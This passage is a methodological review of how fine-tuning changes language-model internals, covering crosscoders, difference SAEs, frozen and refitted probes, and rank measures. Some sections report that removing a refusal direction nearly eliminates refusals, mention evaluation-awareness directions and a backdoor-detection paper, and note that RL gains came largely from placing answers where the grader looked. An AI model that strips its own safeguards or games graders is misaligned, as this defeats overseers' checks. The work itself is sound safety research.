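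Chopra also did not test how far the SAE cosine falls under a random shift of equal size, so it is unclear whether 0.557 is low for a change of that size. A researcher could test this without further training by adding a random vector of the same length as the measured difference to each original activation, then encoding the result and computing the same cosine. Random vectors differ from real changes in many ways, so a second control should use the real differences but add each one to a different token's activation.

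Chopra claims that safety training affects earlier layers than other training. Chopra supports this by counting "flipped" features, meaning those that switched on or off when the original activations were shifted along the main directions of change. WildJailbreak had 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and no other task had more at layer 7. But Chopra kept exactly ten features for each direction that caused an unusual number of flips, so every total is ten times the number of such directions. Three directions met that criterion at layer 7 and one did at layer 22, so the threefold difference does not measure how many features the training disturbed.

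### How well a base model's dictionary fits a tuned model

A fixed dictionary is only useful if it can reconstruct the tuned model's activations. Galichin and colleagues tested this on six pairs of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths each. They trained SAEs on the base models and measured the share of variance that the reconstruction misses. Switching from web text to chat conversations, still on the base model, raised this share by about 5%. Also switching to the tuned model added another 2 to 3%. The base-model SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the tuned models, but this may underestimate the gap, because the tuned-model SAEs had only a quarter as much training data.

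The 2 to 3% reflects the effect of tuning only on how the model handles chat input, since the comparison leaves out the tuned model on web text. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the pretraining data of Qwen's base models.

An earlier explanation for this successful transfer was that the two models' activations are nearly the same. Galichin and colleagues found that the cosine between them was below 0.9 for 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On those tokens they computed two ratios. The first compares the SAE's squared error on the tuned activation with the squared distance between the tuned and base activations:

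explained ratio = |h_tuned − SAE(h_tuned)|² / |h_tuned − h_base|²

The explained ratio was 0.3 to 0.7. The overlap, which is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, was 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, this means they share roughly 18 to 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones.

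The evidence supports the first half of that statement better than the second. With an explained ratio of 0.5, the SAE's error is half as large as the whole squared difference between the models, so a new direction could account for a good part of the difference and still lie entirely within the error. The low overlap also lacks a baseline. Galichin and colleagues did not report how many active features two equally distant activations from a single model share, and they had already selected the tokens on which the models disagreed most.

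They also tried to rebuild Gemma 2 2B's refusal direction from base-model features. The 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the tuned model gave a direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the real one, and removing this rebuilt direction cut the share of safe responses from 1.0 to about 0.1. The 64 features chosen from the base model's activations reached a cosine of only 0.34 and worked poorly, and only 5 features were on both lists. The first result shows that the base-model dictionary contains features that control refusal. The small overlap is weaker evidence of drift, because the tuned model read each request in its chat template and the base model read it as plain text.

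### How a crosscoder produces false "chat-only" features

A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same token and computes one strength for each feature:

f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,tuned · h_tuned + b_j)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has two decoder directions, d_j,base and d_j,tuned. The crosscoder rebuilds h_base from the first set and h_tuned from the second, using the same strengths. If a concept exists only in the tuned model, its base direction should shrink towards zero during training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, summarise this with a relative norm difference:

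Δ_j = ½ × [(|d_j,tuned| − |d_j,base|) / max(|d_j,tuned|, |d_j,base|) + 1]

They call a feature shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, base-only if it is below 0.1, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. So a chat-only feature's direction in the base model is less than a fifth as long as its direction in the chat model.

The original crosscoder design keeps its features sparse with an L1 penalty, f_j × (|d_j,base| + |d_j,tuned|), summed over features. Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can make features look chat-only even when the base model also has the concept.

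The first is complete shrinkage. In a simplified version with a strength of 1, the crosscoder represents a concept of size a with a direction of length d that minimizes the loss (a − d)² + λd. This gives d = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. If λ = 0.8 and a concept has size 1 in the tuned model and 0.3 in the base model, the lengths are 0.6 and 0, so Δ is 1 and the feature counts as chat-only. The true sizes would give a Δ of 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range.

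The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature). Suppose a concept is equally present in both models, with a strength of 2 and directions of length 1. One shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. A base-only and a chat-only feature with the same direction add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and reconstruct the activations equally well. Because the loss is the same either way, the crosscoder may list one concept as both lost and gained. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active on different text, so some of these concepts did change in use.

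To detect both problems, they introduced latent scaling. For a chat-only feature, it finds the multiplier β that best fits the feature's contribution to a target vector y over many tokens:

β = the value that minimises Σ |β × f_j(x) × d_j,tuned − y(x)|²

Minder and colleagues fit the multiplier β separately for the base and tuned models, then divide the base model's β by the tuned model's. To test for shrinkage, they set y to what remains of the activation after subtracting all the other features. In the example above, the remainder is 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the tuned model, so the multipliers are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 1/0.6 = 1.67. Their ratio is 0.3, which is the concept's true relative size. To test for decoupling, they set y to the crosscoder's reconstruction. If another feature supplies the concept in the base model, this ratio is high, much as it is for shared features. They count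 a feature as truly chat-specific if its shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio is below 0.5.

### What changed with a BatchTopK loss

A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations, on average k per token across a batch, and sets the others to zero. It has no penalty on the lengths of its directions, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because two features for one concept take up two of the k places where a shared feature takes one.

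Minder and colleagues trained both kinds on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token:

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Switching from L1 to BatchTopK reduced the number of chat-only features from 3,176 to 134, with the same two models and the same data. Most of the L1 features failed the latent scaling test, while most of the BatchTopK features passed it. But when the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, more of them passed than in the L1 set at every cut-off they tried, so the lower count does not mean that BatchTopK finds fewer real differences. They saw the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

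A test on the models' predictions supports this. Minder and colleagues added selected features to the base model's activation and ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model's predictions early in the response, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the features with the lowest Δ did slightly better than those with the highest. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful features, and the error came from using the lengths of their decoder vectors to judge which ones were new.

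BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one, because the shared feature's total reduction is 1.2. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the top features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but they were more affected by decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific features did not rise.

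The chat template also affects the number of chat-only features. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of these features are mostly active on template tokens, and some may only reflect the base model's lack of training on those tokens. In another group's crosscoder for the same two models, trained without the chat template, 1.6% of features were classified as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder here. That dictionary was also much smaller, so the template may not be the only reason for the difference. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that tuning created from an existing one that tuning made active in new places.

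Later designs are meant to find more of the real differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. Reserved features are exclusive by design, so their presence alone doesn't show that the models differ. The method could learn them even if the two models were identical, so running it on two copies of one model is a useful check. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which deals with narrow fine-tuning, includes a check of this kind. When there was no real difference to find, the Δ values of its non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. Its method found a feature that caused the trained behaviour in all ten test models, while BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four. The paper reports the other six as a 60% false-positive rate, but failing to find a causal feature is closer to a miss.

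### Training a dictionary on the difference

A simpler way to avoid these errors is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this method with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a very small model. The crosscoder's input is both models' activations concatenated, or 1,920 numbers, while the difference SAE's input is 960. A concept that is equally strong in both models cancels out before the SAE is trained, so it can't turn into a false pair of features.

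In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) first trained a BatchTopK SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to pick out its chat-specific features. This worked well, but it requires a dictionary for the whole chat model before any comparison, and it tends to miss old features that the chat model uses in new contexts. They then trained an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, so it covers only what changed.

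Subtracting the base model's activations from the tuned model's hides whether a feature is new or only got stronger. A feature that goes from strength 3 to 5 and one that goes from 0 to 2 both have a difference of 2. A difference SAE also learns anything else that separates the two sets of activations, including the effect of a chat template used with only one model.

### One dictionary across a reinforcement learning run

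Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, again an already tuned model, on math problems for 600 steps with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared inside a required wrapper, such as an answer tag. They then trained a pooled dictionary, a single TopK SAE, on activations from all 13 saved checkpoints and tracked each feature's average strength.

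The features that grew most were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas and paragraph or step breaks. Those that shrank were active on the things and units in the problem and on connecting text. To find out whether the model had improved at math, the researchers scored each answer in three ways. Strict accuracy counts correct answers in the wrapper, lenient accuracy counts correct answers with or without it, and the tag rate counts all answers in the wrapper, correct or not.

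| | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| After training | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |
| Before training, with amplified features added | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, but lenient accuracy rose by only 0.033, which is small relative to its confidence interval (0.233 to 0.396 after training). Most of the apparent gain came from the model putting answers where the grader checked for them. Adding the amplified features' directions to the untrained model's activations reproduced the effect, but adding random directions did not. According to the abstract, this steering recovers around 80% of the gain, though in these figures the steered model scores slightly higher than the trained one.

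The conclusion holds for short training, but when Du, Tang and colleagues trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, a real improvement in math, and the tag rate reached 0.983. How training compares with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, also depends on the benchmark. On GSM8K, the examples raised the untrained model's accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the trained model's 0.760 without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 0.360 to 0.452, while training raised it to 0.614.

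The dictionary leaves about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so the study could have missed a change in reasoning that lies in the unexplained part. The identity of the features also depends on the SAE. The researchers trained other kinds of SAE on the same activations and matched up the directions that grew most. Among the sparse kinds, the matches had a cosine of about 0.30, compared with about 0.05 for random directions. Du, Tang and colleagues therefore rely on the broad pattern of more formatting and less content, which appeared with every kind of SAE, and they limit claims about individual features to sparse SAEs.

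## Separating direction from magnitude with probes

A linear probe covers one property at a time, such as whether a request is harmful, while a sparse dictionary spreads a change over thousands of features. With a single property, researchers can measure separately how far the direction between the two classes has turned and how much the distance between them has changed. Most studies instead report one score, usually the AUC, which can stay almost constant while the direction and the distance both change a lot.

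### Angle, distance, spread and AUC

A comparison of a base and a tuned model should give four quantities, where r is each model's contrast direction:

- the angle θ between the two directions, whose cosine is their cosine similarity
- the distance between the class means, |r|, in each model
- the spread within the classes, s, which is the standard deviation of a class along the direction
- the AUC of a probe

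Distance and spread combine into the separation, d′ = |r| / s, which is the distance in standard deviations. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, the separation fixes the AUC:

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two random scores, and the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of a single score.

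The AUC depends only on the ratio of distance to spread. Class means 10 units apart with a spread of 5 give an AUC of 0.92, and so do means 20 apart with a spread of 10. In the first case, the AUC rises to 0.98 if the distance grows to 15 or if the spread shrinks to 3.3. Shifting all scores by the same amount doesn't change the AUC, because the ranking stays the same. If researchers refit the probe on the tuned model, rotating the direction doesn't change the AUC either, because the new probe follows the new direction.

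A score near 1 leaves no room for growth to show:

| Separation (standard deviations) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.760 | 0.921 | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.99999 |

Increasing the separation between two classes by 50% raises the AUC by 0.06 if they start 2 standard deviations apart, but by only 0.002 if they start 4 apart. In the second case, a paper that rounds to two decimals would report 1.00 before and after. If the measured AUC is exactly 1, the formula that converts AUC to separation gives no finite value, so researchers have to compute the separation from the means and the spread.

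Sampling noise inflates the distance between means. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean activations for two random samples of 200 prompts from the same class are then about 6.4 apart, although the true distance is zero. To avoid this, researchers can compute the direction on half the prompts and measure the distance along it on the other half.

### A worked example

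Suppose the base model's classes lie 2 standard deviations apart, which gives a probe an AUC of 0.92. Fine-tuning increases the distance to 3 standard deviations and rotates the direction between the classes by 30°. The probe trained on the base model measures only the distance along its own direction, which is 3 × cos 30° = 2.60, so its AUC is Φ(2.60/√2) = 0.97. A new probe trained on the tuned model measures the full distance and has an AUC of 0.98.

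Tuning increased the separation by half and turned the direction by 30°. A researcher who compares 0.97 with 0.98 would correctly conclude that the old probe still works, but might also wrongly conclude that tuning left the property alone. If the direction had turned by 48° instead, the growth and the rotation would have cancelled out, and the old probe would have measured 3 × cos 48° = 2.0 and scored 0.92, as it did on the base model.

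The angle alone is just as ambiguous. In the example, the base contrast is (2, 0), with a spread of 1 in every direction, and the tuned contrast is (2.60, 1.50). Tuning has increased the component along the old direction from 2 to 2.60 and added a component of 1.50 at a right angle to it. A tuned contrast of (1.73, 1.00) is also turned by 30°, but its component along the old direction has shrunk to 1.73 and its length is still 2. Reporting the tuned contrast's component along the old direction, as well as the angle, distinguishes the two cases.

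### Frozen and refitted probes

Using both a frozen probe from the base model and a refitted probe on the tuned model gives four possible outcomes:

| Frozen | Refitted | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | The old direction still separates the classes, though the angle and the separation may have changed. |
| fails | works | The property is still linearly readable, but along another direction or at another threshold. |
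| fails | fails | A linear probe cannot read the property at this layer and token. |
| works | fails | The refitted probe probably had too little data or overfitted. |

A frozen probe can fail where a refitted one works even if the direction has not changed. Accuracy depends on a threshold, so a shift shared by all activations can sharply lower the frozen probe's accuracy. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a frozen probe with low accuracy and high AUC needs only a new threshold.

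If both probes fail, the tuned model may have lost information about the property, or it may hold that information at another layer or token, so researchers should test several layers and tokens before reporting a loss. If both probes work, they show only that the information is present. Researchers need an intervention to find out whether the model uses it.

Researchers need a refitted probe to distinguish a moved direction from a lost property, but they cannot tell from that probe alone whether the direction moved. Ravulapalli and Chadha showed with a recall task that the results of frozen and refitted probes can change differently during post-training.

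### Control tasks and text-only classifiers

A refitted probe on a model of width 4,096 has 4,096 weights, often more than there are training prompts, so the probe itself can learn a lot. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes predicted a property of each word, such as its part of speech. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels follow no pattern, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

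A hypothetical probe that scores 97% on the real task and 93% on the control has a selectivity of 4 points, so its high score is weak evidence of how the model organises language. Researchers comparing a model before and after tuning should compute selectivity for both versions. If the real score rises from 0.85 to 0.90 while the control score rises from 0.60 to 0.66, tuning made the activations easier to probe in general, and the gain is not specific to the property being probed.

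Shuffling the labels of whole prompts is a weaker check, although papers often present the two as equivalent. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained probes to separate math problems from factual questions in the small model Qwen3-0.6B. With shuffled labels, the AUC on held-out prompts fell to 0.48. This rules out a leak between training and test prompts. But any probe would score about 0.5 here, however well it memorises, because one prompt's random label carries no information about another's.

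A classifier trained on the same labels, but only on the words of the prompt, shows how much of a probe's score can be achieved without a language model. Nabi matched the two groups for length, which cut the AUC of a classifier based on length alone to 0.66. A classifier based on word counts still reached 0.991, against 1.00 for the probe. The base and tuned models receive the same words, so a refitted probe would probably do well on almost any version of the model. Its success after tuning is therefore weak evidence that training preserved anything in particular.

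### Four base models and their successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is the most complete attempt to measure these quantities separately. It tests whether a probe that detects harmful requests in a base model still works on the models that developers make from it. Tsatsos used four base models and two successors of each, the developer's own Instruct model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning each base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with its larger model R1.

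All models read the prompts as raw text, with no template and no start token, so the tokens matched exactly across models. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens and trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, while the same question about a person is not. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups of prompt types and tested it on the eighth, rotating which group was held out. The frozen probe kept both its weights and the base model's scaling of each coordinate.

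| Base model and its AUC | Successor | Angle | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Growth in separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.878 | distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 1% |
| | Instruct | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.908 | distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 11% |
| | Instruct | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 0.899 | distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 12% |
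| | Instruct | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 0.931 | distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 16% |
| | Instruct | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 10% |

The last column is approximate because it comes from applying the AUC formula to the average scores of the base model's probe and the refitted probe. Tsatsos does not report these values.

The directions turned by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the turn did not predict the change. AUC fell most with a 35° turn, but a 34.9° turn lowered it by only 0.003. In three of the four families, the Instruct model's direction turned less than the distilled model's and its separation grew more. This difference between the two kinds of training barely appears in AUC. The growth figures are uncertain, though. The test groups share most of their training data, so even the paper's intervals, about ±0.01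 to ±0.04 in AUC, are too narrow.

The angle also depends on how the coordinates are scaled, because a few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and dominate a cosine computed on raw activations. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosine between the base and distilled directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave a stable 0.82. Using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the cosines by at most 0.013.

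#### Is 35° a lot?

Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. These include one direction for each of the 35 ways to divide the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three are based on whether a prompt starts with "How", contains a capitalised word after the first word, or is longer than the median.

Under distillation, the safety direction turned more than all 35 group directions in three families and less than all of them in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the gaps were only about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction in every family. A paper that reported only "distillation rotates the safety direction by 35°" would be accurate, but readers would take it for a finding about safety. Tsatsos gives these controls only for the distilled models, so it is unclear whether the 17° turns in the two larger Qwen Instruct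 models are small or typical for instruction tuning.

For comparison, Noël found a 68° angle between differently worded framings within a single model. That is roughly twice the largest rotation here, though Noël studied other models and another concept.

#### Why the frozen probe kept working

If the classes were equal round clouds and the frozen probe lost separation only through rotation, it would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation that a refitted probe finds. For the distilled models, this formula predicts 82% to 86%, but the frozen probes kept 88% to 98%. One explanation is that real classes are not round, and part of the rotation is in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the score.

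The evidence for this is weak. The excess over the prediction was positive in all four distilled models, but the interval included zero in three of them. The excess was positive in some Instruct models and negative in others. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory.

The frozen probes' threshold held up less well than their AUC. Tsatsos also applied the probes to a second set of 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, 655 toxic prompts and 500 ordinary instructions. At the default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Yet the AUC for telling these prompts from the toxic ones changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. The scores seem to have shifted upward together, and an auditor who looked only at the AUC would not expect the increase in false alarms.

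#### The second set and the text-only classifier

On the second set, the AUC changes across all eight successors ranged from −0.015 to +0.053, so the transfer result held. AUC rose for all the Instruct models. Among the distilled models, it rose clearly for Llama (+0.042) and fell slightly for the 32B Qwen.

Refitting the probe did not always improve its score on new data. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the frozen probe scored about 0.763 and the refitted one 0.735. Both were trained only on XSTest's 450 prompts, so a refitted probe is not a reliable upper limit when the test prompts come from another source.

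The second set, OR-Bench, also changed what the probes appear to detect. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier, which used short strings of characters, had an AUC of 0.728, and the base models' probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the same classifier scored 0.640, and the probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.20. The Llama-3.1-8B probe scored only 0.669 there, and its interval overlapped the classifier's.

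Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. This also limits the transfer result, because a frozen probe that mostly responds to alarming words would keep working after almost any fine-tuning. The claim is strongest for the 32B model, whose probe beat the text-only classifier by 0.20 on both sets, and weakest for Llama.

Because the prompts were raw text, the table shows how training changed the way the model processes ordinary text. The angles could be larger under a chat template.

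### What other studies matched

Several other studies compare directions or probes across training stages. Their conclusions seem to conflict because they measure different quantities and use different inputs.

#### Truthfulness and refusal

Du and colleagues found that the truthfulness direction stays much the same after post-training, but the refusal direction changes. They used different kinds of evidence for the two findings.

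For truthfulness, the base and tuned models received the same statements in the same format. On six sets of statements, the frozen probe's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differed from the refitted probe's by −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points, and the frozen probe did better on three sets. On the Instruct version of Mistral-7B, the differences ranged from −0.2 to +4.7 points. Together with the high cosines, these results are good evidence that the old direction still works. The paper gives no class distances, so it does not show whether the separation grew.

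The refusal comparison did not use matched prompt formats. The tuned models received their official chat templates, while the base models received templates that the researchers wrote, which for the Llama-3.1-8B base model was plain text with "User:" and "Assistant:". The token positions also differed, because the method searches all positions and layers for the most effective direction. It chose the fourth token from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model.

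The fourth token from the end of the base prompt probably lies at or near the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction instead of a refusal direction. The low cosine between Llama's base and Instruct directions could therefore come largely from comparing harmfulness with refusal. It might also be a real effect of training, but the design can't distinguish between these explanations.

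The paper also tested Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, using the same layer and token position for the base and tuned versions of each model and chat-style markers in the base prompts. Removing the base model's direction from the tuned Qwen model cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the tuned model's own direction. In Gemma, removing the base model's direction cut refusals only from 98% to 87%, while removing the tuned model's own direction cut them to 0%.

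The Qwen results also show why length should be reported separately. Removing a direction depends only on where it points, because the formula scales it to length one. Adding it while the model processes harmless requests uses its full length. When added this way, the base model's direction raised refusals to only 27%, compared with 68% for the tuned model's own direction. A base direction that points roughly the same way but is shorter would produce this pattern. Measuring both lengths would test this explanation.

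#### Evaluation awareness across OLMo 3

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed a direction through the training stages of OLMo 3 at 7B and 32B. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt written as if by a real user and one as if by an AI evaluator. The directions from the SFT, DPO and final reasoning checkpoints had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other (angles below 4°). Their cosine with the base model's direction was much lower, at 0.72 for the 7B model (44°) and 0.83 for the 32B model (34°). The AUC rose after SFT and then stayed about level.

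The cosines suggest that SFT changes the direction and later stages preserve it, but a change in prompt format could also explain the drop. The paper formats prompts with "each model's official chat template", and it is unclear what the base model received. If it received plain text, the format changed at the same step where the cosine drops. This would not affect the agreement among the three tuned checkpoints, provided that they shared one template. Those cosines come from unscaled activations, which gave higher values than scaled ones in Tsatsos's data, so 0.998 may be somewhat inflated.

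The AUC at each stage uses a newly computed direction, so the rise could come from a better direction or from a larger separation along the old one. Applying the base model's direction to the SFT model, with the same prompts and format, would show which.

#### Reinforcement learning and a cosine of 0.45

Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version of it trained on math problems with GRPO, using the same prompt format for both. The direction separating math problems from factual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.453 between the two models across 28 layers. Refitted probes scored an AUC of 1.00 on both models. Nabi concludes that training preserved the information and changed its geometry.

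Nabi did not run a frozen probe, so it remains unknown whether the old direction stopped working. If the classes lie 6 standard deviations apart and each spreads equally in all directions, a frozen direction with a cosine of 0.45 still separates them by 2.7 standard deviations and scores 0.97. Both refitted scores are at the ceiling, so they can't show whether the separation between the classes grew or shrank.

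The cosine also has no reference value. Within the base model, the cosine between the contrast direction and a trained probe's weights averaged 0.85 and was about 0.73 near layer 15. Both directions separated the classes almost perfectly, so some difference between good directions is normal. Nabi lists the lack of unrelated control directions as a limitation. The average cosine between the two models' activations on the same prompt was only 0.49 at the last layer, which suggests the whole representation moved, as it did under distillation in Tsatsos's study.

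The effect of reinforcement learning on a model's internals seems to vary widely. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models that other researchers had trained from the same base models with reinforcement learning alone. Their safety directions had a cosine of at least 0.999 with those of the base models, and the frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos dropped these models from the study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. Differences in learning rate, training length or model size could explain the gap between 0.999 and 0.45. Nabi did not train the GRPO checkpoint and makes no claim about its settings.

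Averaging over layers also hides large differences between them. Nabi's cosines were high in early layers, fell to 0.17 near layer 15 and partly recovered. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, an early forum post on Llama 2 7B, described a similar fall and recovery for behaviours such as sycophancy. For some behaviours, the cosine returned to about 0.9 around layer 11. The post does not state the prompt format.

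#### Preference training

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods of preference training on three small models. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, although the paper calls them base models. The probes had to tell a preferred answer from a rejected one, and the researchers refitted them for every checkpoint. Five of the seven conditions had these AUCs:

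| | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.906 | 0.876 | 0.907 | 0.959 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.938 | 0.908 | 0.938 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.852 | 0.904 | 0.971 |

KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, while DPO needs pairs. The paper concludes that DPO degrades the separability of preferences, while KTO preserves or improves it. The table supports the claim about DPO for Llama and Qwen but not for SmolLM3. KTO raised the score in all three families, so "preserves" understates its effect. For Llama, DPO lowered AUC by 0.03 and KTO raised it by 0.07, which under the AUC formula correspond to about 12% less separation and about 56% more.

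A gain that large is suspicious because KTO used the same very small learning rate as DPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷. Each method's probe examples also came from the version of the dataset that matched the method. The KTO version has separate answers instead of pairs, which may have made the probe's task easier. An easier task is a less likely explanation for GRPO, because PPO used the same version of the data as GRPO and scored the same as the untrained models.

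Each probe comes from the layer that worked best for its checkpoint, which in Llama was layer 11 before training and layer 24 after KTO. According to the main text, activations are read at the last token of each answer. The appendix instead gives the last token of the prompt, where two answers to the same prompt would have identical activations. The paper does not state the chat format for the probes.

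Sinha and colleagues also report the length of the probe's weight vector as a sign of how prominent the preference signal is. That length depends on the scale of the activations, because doubling the activations halves the weights the probe needs. In Llama, the length fell from 24.9 to 14.5 after KTO, even as the AUC rose. Running the untrained models on the KTO version of the data, at the same layer, would show how much of the 0.980 AUC was there before any training.

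## Measuring the rank of a change against noise

Probes, lenses and sparse dictionaries all read activations, so their results depend on a prompt. Researchers can avoid prompts by comparing the weights themselves. For each weight matrix W, they subtract the base model's version from the tuned model's:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

Researchers often summarise this update by its rank, the number of independent directions it uses. The rank suggests whether the change is small and targeted (low rank) or diffuse (high rank). But common measures of rank can give very different values for the same matrix, and a value is hard to interpret without knowing what the same measure gives for random numbers.

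### Five measures of rank

Almost every update from ordinary fine-tuning has full rank in the strict sense, because none of its singular values is exactly zero. Researchers therefore use measures that depend on the relative sizes of the singular values. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the update's singular values, and let pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² be the share of the energy in direction i.

- Threshold count: how many singular values are at least 1% of the largest.
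- 90% energy rank: the effective rank that Nakamura used for activation differences, with a cut-off of 90% of the energy instead of 95%.
- Entropy effective rank: exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ.
- Participation ratio: 1 / Σpᵢ².
- Stable rank: 1 / p₁, the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction.

If a matrix has n equal singular values and the rest are zero, its energy rank is 0.9n and the other four measures equal n. The measures diverge when the nonzero singular values are unequal. Suppose a 100 × 100 update has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. The energies, or squared singular values, sum to 100 + 99 = 199.

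All 100 singular values exceed the threshold of 0.1, so the threshold count is 100. Ninety percent of the energy is 179.1. Reaching that takes the strongest direction, which contributes 100, and 80 others, so the energy rank is 81. The participation ratio is 199² / (100² + 99), or about 3.9, and the stable rank is 199/100, or about 2.0. The entropy effective rank is about 88.

The measures differ in how much weight they give to the strongest directions. Three of them belong, exactly or nearly, to one family, the Rényi ranks:

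R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

The formula counts the nonzero directions at α = 0, gives the participation ratio at α = 2, and approaches the stable rank as α goes to infinity. For any matrix, R_α never increases with α, so a stable rank far below the threshold count is not a finding about fine-tuning. The useful quantity is the difference between each measure and its value for noise.

### What random numbers score

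The singular values of a matrix of independent random numbers are not all equal, but the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts how they spread. If a large m × n matrix has entries with mean 0 and variance s², its squared singular values fill the range from s²(√m − √n)² to s²(√m + √n)², and the shape of the distribution depends only on the ratio of m to n. The upper end of the range is the energy of the strongest direction. The total energy is about mns², because each of the mn entries contributes s² on average. Dividing the total by the strongest gives the expected stable rank:

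stable rank of noise ≈ mn / (√m + √n)²

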